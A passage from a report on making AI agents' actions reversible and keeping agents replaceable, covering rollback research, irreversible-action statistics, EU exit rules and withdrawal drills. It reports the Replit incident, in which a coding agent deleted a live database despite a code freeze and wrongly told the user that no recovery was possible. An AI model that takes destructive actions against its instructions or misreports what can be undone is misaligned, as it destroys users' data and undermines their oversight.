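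They also wrote 45 tasks that each included a harmful step. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm was done, and stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The same team designed the tasks and the system, which makes Cordon's perfect score less impressive. When people had to approve every risky step, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, a delay most firms would accept.

These systems are still mostly research prototypes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world, such as a payment.

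### Actions that other companies must help to reverse

A firm can restore its own files, but it can't take back a payment from someone else's account on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several new recovery systems and finds that all of them depend on how the outside service behaves. One of them, Planarian, records a compensating action for each remote change, which helps only if such an action exists and succeeds. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make matters worse, because the agent may have no record of a payment made after the checkpoint and may make it again.

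Chan and colleagues note that some industries already undo actions routinely, as when banks void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts. They would extend this practice to agents. For example, two people's agents could trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that someone hijacked one of the agents.

Sellers have reasons to resist letting customers' agents undo orders. Frequent cancellations make it harder for an online shop to predict demand, and someone has to pay for handling the requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits exceed these costs, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges. A modest rule would require payment services to recognise idempotency keys, which prevent duplicate payments without giving anyone a new right to cancel.

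An advantage of rollback is that a firm can start using it without waiting for others. Chan and colleagues contrast it with identity systems for agents, which are useful only if other parties recognise them.

### How many actions nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions "appear to be irreversible", such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is based on 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call using the accompanying instructions and conversation history. Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not read the customers' data.

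Even at a share of 0.8%, irreversible actions can add up because agents act very often. If a country's agents took a million actions a day, 8,000 of them would be irreversible, or 2.9 million a year. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a single task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

Because few agent actions are irreversible, people could check each of those carefully. If each check took two minutes, checking a million actions a day would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Checking only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 33. A firm can do this only if its software recognises irreversible actions before they happen, which depends on someone having classified each tool correctly.

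The average is a poor guide to any particular firm. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, which involves many small file edits that are easy to reverse. In the Ann Lee example, every task at the refund desk ends in an email that can't be unsent, so a third of the agents' actions are irreversible. As agents spread from programming to customer service and finance, the overall share of irreversible actions could easily rise.

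Anthropic also had to judge each call separately, so it could not see how actions combine. Deleting a file and deleting its backup can each look harmless alone, but together they destroy the data. On the other hand, some of the calls came from tests, in which an "irreversible" payment may have moved no money. The true share could therefore be above or below 0.8%.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing.

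According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

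According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature includes "any database changes" but affects the "development environment", so a customer could reasonably have wondered whether it covered live data. The feature worked, but Lemkin could find this out only by trying it in an emergency. If he had believed the agent and not tried the rollback, he would have lost the data even though it was recoverable.

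Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it stops an agent from reaching live data by mistake and doesn't depend on anyone remembering how to restore that data.

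Lemkin's surprise was a pleasant one. A firm that trusts a backup and then discovers it is broken will be much worse off. The way to avoid this is to rehearse:

1. Copy the system and let the agent carry out a typical task on the copy.
2. Undo the task with the tools that staff would use in an emergency.
3. Compare the result with the original, including file permissions.
4. Record how long it took, and repeat the exercise whenever the agent or the connected software changes.

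To test whether payments can be recalled, a firm can send £1 to an account of its own and try to recall it. The firm should not rely on the agent to say what can be undone.

### Undoing and wider delegation

A good undo function may lead people to supervise agents less. Chan and colleagues call this moral hazard: if mistakes are easy to reverse, developers have less reason to build in oversight and users have less reason to watch closely, while whoever runs the rollback bears the cost. They suggest treating rollback like insurance, with a premium or an excess, so that careless users pay part of the cost.

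People seem to delegate more as they get used to agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it. The ability to undo changes plausibly plays a part, since programmers can usually go back to an earlier version of their code, but Anthropic did not test this.

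Delegating more work to agents can cancel out the benefit of being able to undo their actions. Suppose a firm learns to reverse 90% of its agents' errors and, feeling safer, gives them ten times as much work. If the error rate stays the same, the firm ends up with as many lasting errors as before, and it now depends on agents for far more of its work.

Even if the firm delegated the same amount of work, being able to undo its agents' actions would not make the agents easier to replace or remove. Reversing a wrong refund corrects one decision, but it doesn't train a clerk or give the payment system a screen for manual entry. A refund desk that could undo every mistake within the hour would still need 45 more clerks if it had to withdraw its agents.

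## Keeping agents replaceable and removable

The refund desk needs those 45 clerks only if it has to work without agents. If a regulator bans only the model it uses, the shop can install another supplier's agent without hiring anyone. A firm can exit by replacing an agent, which means giving its work to another agent, or by removing it, which means giving the work to people or conventional software, or no longer doing the work. An integration is reversible if the firm can exit at a known cost and within a known time. A bank with three AI suppliers and nobody left who can assess a loan could replace an agent in days but would struggle to remove one.

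### What a firm needs to change supplier

A firm can itself keep most of what a new agent would need, starting with the instructions. These usually mix the firm's rules with wording that suits one model. "Refunds above £100 need a photograph" is a rule any agent could follow, while a line telling the agent to apologise only once may be there because one model apologises too much. If the firm stores its rules separately in plain text, it only has to rewrite the model-specific wording when it changes models.

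The firm should also hold the passwords and access keys for the tools its agent uses. Some agents keep notes between tasks, such as a note on which warehouse often mislabels parcels. The firm should regularly export these notes in a form people can read, and check that another agent can use them.

To test a replacement, the firm needs past cases with agreed right answers. If the shop gives a second agent 500 old refund requests and it gets five wrong, its error rate on the test is 1%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The shop could use this test to spot a bad agent, but not to tell a good one from a fairly good one. It should include many difficult cases and repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its model.

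The second agent could then handle 5% of live requests all year, or 450 a week. The shop would find expired passwords and software changes during normal work rather than in an emergency. It should also check which model each supplier uses, because two products built on the same model would both stop working if that model became unavailable.

The contract should set a minimum notice period for withdrawing a model and require the supplier to return the firm's data in a usable format. But notice clauses can't help when a government orders an immediate suspension, as with Claude Fable 5, so the second agent has to be working already.

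### What a firm needs to stop using agents

Conventional software is often the cheapest fallback. Many refunds follow a fixed rule that an ordinary program can apply, such as refunding unopened items returned on time. If a program could settle half of the 9,000 weekly requests that agents now handle, removing the agents would require about 23 extra clerks instead of 45. While the agents are in use, the shop has to keep that program working, along with screens where clerks can enter decisions by hand.

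People have to take over the rest, and the skill-loss model suggests that much depends on how fast they relearn. Former clerks could spend one day a month settling real refunds, seeing the agent's answer only after making their own decision. This would keep them in practice and check the agent's work. But they will leave over time. If a fifth leave each year, about eight of the 15 will remain after three years, so the shop has to train newcomers in a job that hardly exists any more.

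A firm should also limit how many processes depend on one agent. If one agent handles refunds, stock corrections and supplier payments, a single fault stops all three. Splitting the work among three agents reduces that risk, but it does not help if all agents are restricted at once, because the same 15 former clerks may be the fallback for every process. The firm should count each person's hours only once across all its fallback plans.

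| Preparation | If a regulator bans one model | If it restricts all agents |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier, already tested | Takes over the work | No use |
| Standard tool connections | Let the new agent reach the same systems | Some use, if clerks' software can share them |
| Rules in plain language | Instruct the new agent | Instruct the clerks |
| Past cases with right answers | Test the new agent | Test returning clerks |
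| Conventional software and manual screens | Fill the gap during the change | Take over the simple work and give clerks a way in |
| Staff in practice | Fill the gap during the change | Take over the difficult work |

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, gives agents and tools a common way to connect. Once someone writes a connector for a stock system, any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Linking four agents to ten tools then takes 14 pieces of software, one for each agent and each tool, instead of as many as 40 separate connectors.

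This makes it cheaper to leave a supplier, but also cheaper to install agents. Suppose a custom connection takes the shop three weeks of engineering, so it connects its refund agent to only three systems. Changing supplier would mean rebuilding all three connections, which would take nine weeks. If the protocol cuts the time to two days per connection, the shop might connect twelve systems, and changing supplier would take only some testing. But to remove agents, the shop would need a manual way into all twelve systems. At the rate in the earlier estimate, that would take 96 weeks of engineers' time instead of 24, and cost £192,000 instead of £48,000.

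Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether firms that use the protocol connect agents to more systems. The harm may also be smaller, because a connector is ordinary software and programmers could build a screen for clerks on top of it. A firm could make it a rule to connect an agent to a system only if people can still use that system without the agent.

A regulator who promotes common standards should expect agents to spread faster. If easier installation raised the growth rate of adoption among large firms from 0.69 to 0.8, the trigger for an 18-month response would fall from 35% to 31% adoption.

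### The EU Data Act

Two European laws already require preparations for an exit, and both deal mainly with replacement. The European Union's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 to "data processing services", which broadly means cloud computing. It requires contracts to let a customer leave in this way:

1. The customer gives notice. The contract can't require more than two months.
2. The supplier helps with the move for up to 30 days and keeps the service running. If it can show within 14 working days of the request that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend this period once.
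3. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the supplier erases it.

A straightforward move could therefore take three months, and a difficult one nine months. Suppliers may charge customers for their own costs of making the switch until 12 January 2027, when switching must become free. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), a supplier may still pass on the cost of transferring data out when a customer uses two services in parallel.

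Customers can take the data they put in and the data the service produced, but not the supplier's trade secrets. For an agent, that probably covers the firm's instructions and the record of the agent's work. It is less clear whether it covers stored memory in a format that only the supplier's software can use. Software suppliers have to provide open interfaces and export data in a machine-readable form. The Commission explains that no supplier has to help rebuild the service elsewhere, so the firm still has to make the new agent work after getting its data back.

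The Act never mentions AI models as a category, so it is unsettled how far it covers agents. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, the lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the Act very likely covers a model that businesses reach through a programming interface and pay for by usage. It probably doesn't cover a consumer chatbot, because the user is buying answers rather than computing resources. For products in between, coverage depends on how much the customer can configure, and a system built mostly for one client is exempt from some of the duties. By this reasoning, the Act would probably cover a refund agent that the shop sets up on a cloud platform, but it might not cover one from a company that charges per refund settled.

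Leaving can still be expensive. Mondaq reports that some large suppliers expect customers who leave early to keep paying until a fixed term ends. It is also unclear whether a customer can end such a contract early, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. A shop ordered to stop using agents three months into a three-year contract could be billed for the other 33 months, so its contract should end the fees if a regulator bans their use.

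Pending amendments would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving early and exempt some contracts made before the Act applied, but would leave the disputed definition unchanged. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

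The Act's switching rules apply when the customer decides to leave. They set no minimum notice for a supplier that ends the service, so they would not have given a customer in Cursor's position more time to prepare for losing OpenAI's models. The rules also let a customer leave without choosing a new supplier, but they do not ensure that anyone can take over the work.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

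The European Union's (2022) Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is stricter but covers only the financial sector, including banks and insurers. It requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. According to *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a summary of the rules by the software company Orbiq, the firm must identify alternatives and document, test and review its exit plan. The contract must also provide for a transition period, in which the supplier keeps working while the firm switches suppliers or brings the service in-house.

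RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes the practical test of an exit as whether a firm can end or move the service without interrupting the function for longer than the firm can tolerate. There is no single deadline for completing an exit, and the tolerable interruption might be minutes for an agent that approves card payments or weeks for one that drafts quarterly reports.

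Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, treats AI as a network and information system under DORA, whatever its use, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin wants firms to assess their dependence on suppliers, make sure they can move models and training data, and keep credible exit strategies. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025) also has a chapter on running and decommissioning AI systems. But the guidance isn't binding, and other countries' supervisors may take a different view.

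Much depends on whether an agent supports a critical or important function. A bank might reasonably decide that an agent that summarises customers' emails does not support such a function, and then let staff rely on the summaries for lending decisions. The bank should reconsider that decision whenever it expands the agent's role.

Even where DORA clearly applies, a bank could probably meet the exit requirement by arranging a second AI supplier. That would protect customers if the first supplier failed, but it would not help if a government restricted all agents. A regulator who wants banks to be able to work without agents would have to require that separately.

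### A withdrawal drill

A firm can best test an exit plan by switching the agent off for a set period and recording what happens. It should write down the passing thresholds beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. In a replacement drill, the second agent takes over. In a removal drill, the firm has to switch off other AI tools too, because clerks may otherwise paste the requests into a chatbot.

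Suppose the refund desk's agents normally settle 600 requests a week for the shoe department. The shop switches them off there for four weeks and brings back five former clerks. In its withdrawal plan, the shop assumes that returning clerks start at 40% of an experienced clerk's speed and learn at the five-week rate from the earlier estimate, so they should be keeping up with new requests after about two weeks.

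| Measure | Pass | Fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore service, so that clerks keep up with new requests | 3 weeks or less | More than 3 weeks | 4 weeks (fail) |
| Largest backlog | 300 requests or fewer | More than 300 | 380 (fail) |
| Error rate in a checked sample | 2% or less | More than 2% | 1.5% (pass) |
| Requests nobody could settle | None | Any | 12 (fail) |

The 12 requests came from customers who had paid partly with gift cards. The agent had stored the rule for these requests in its memory and nobody had written it down anywhere else, a gap the shop can fix in an afternoon.

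Slow learning is a bigger problem. After four weeks each clerk was settling 120 requests a week, instead of the 146 predicted in the plan. That fits a learning rate of ten weeks rather than five. If the whole desk learns at this slower rate, the shop will get back to 90% of its normal volume in week 28 instead of week 18. Keeping the agents working until the clerks can take over would then delay the withdrawal by ten weeks.

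A government that found the same delay in many firms would have to lower its trigger. Suppose it had planned a 12-month response, including the 18 weeks. With the growth rate of 0.69 and the ceiling of 60%, it would have set its trigger at 43%. With ten more weeks, it would have to lower the trigger to 40%. If it kept the trigger at 43%, adoption would reach 63% before the withdrawal took effect.

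The drill cost the shop about £16,000 for the five clerks' wages and a contractor to clear the backlog. It probably made withdrawal look easier than it would be, because the clerks knew the drill was coming, the shop could choose good ones, and no other shop was trying to hire them. It also didn't test how long recruiting 30 people from outside would take. The shop should therefore treat the measured time as a minimum. It should also repeat the drill each year, because former clerks leave or forget how to do the work.

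A small drill can also miss connections between systems. Switching off all the refund agents for one day would show whether the stock records or fraud checks stall without them, but it would delay about 1,300 decisions. If even a short interruption could injure someone, as with an agent that checks medicine doses, the firm should run the drill on a copy of the system.

### What spare capacity is worth

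Preparing for an exit costs money every year but helps only if the exit happens. A preparation is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the chance of needing it that year multiplied by what it would save. The next table applies this to the refund desk, using the costs from the earlier estimate, including £6.75 for each late refund. The yearly costs of the screens and the second supplier are assumptions.

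| Preparation | Yearly cost | Saving if needed | Worth buying if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a second supplier ready | £20,000 | £243,000 | 8% |
| Keep the manual screens working | £10,000 | £129,000 | 8% |
| Have 15 former clerks practise one day a month | £25,200 | £60,750 | 41% |
| Employ 45 spare clerks | £1,638,000 | At most £896,250 | Never |

The second supplier is useful only if the shop loses its present one, and the saving is based on the assumption that setting up a new agent would otherwise take four weeks. The other three measures are for a sudden withdrawal of all agents. Keeping the screens lets returning clerks start at once and saves the £48,000 for reconnecting the systems. The figure for practice depends on one day a month being enough to keep a clerk fully skilled, which the shop would have to test.

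Keeping spare clerks for a year would cost more than the entire withdrawal they were meant to ease, so full removability isn't worth the money here. Practice is also hard to justify, because a late refund does little damage. If each late case cost £100, as it might for an urgent benefits payment, the same practice would be worth paying for even if the chance of withdrawal were just 3% a year.

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a restriction on all agents is. The restrictions of 2026 mostly targeted particular models or suppliers, so a self-interested firm will probably pay for a second supplier first and neglect its manual fallback. It will also ignore how its own hiring would affect other firms if all agents were withdrawn. Governments therefore have a reason to require a manual fallback for essential work, such as payroll or medical records, while letting online shops decide for themselves.

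Some work, such as booking meetings, needs no fallback. Other work has grown far beyond what any staff the firm could afford would be able to do by hand, but the firm can still keep a fallback for the most important part. If 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests involve large sums, its five current clerks and five others kept in practice could handle those while the other 8,000 waited. Keeping the extra five in practice would cost £8,400 a year. If none of the work can wait and the firm can't afford a fallback, it should leave enough of the work with people from the start.
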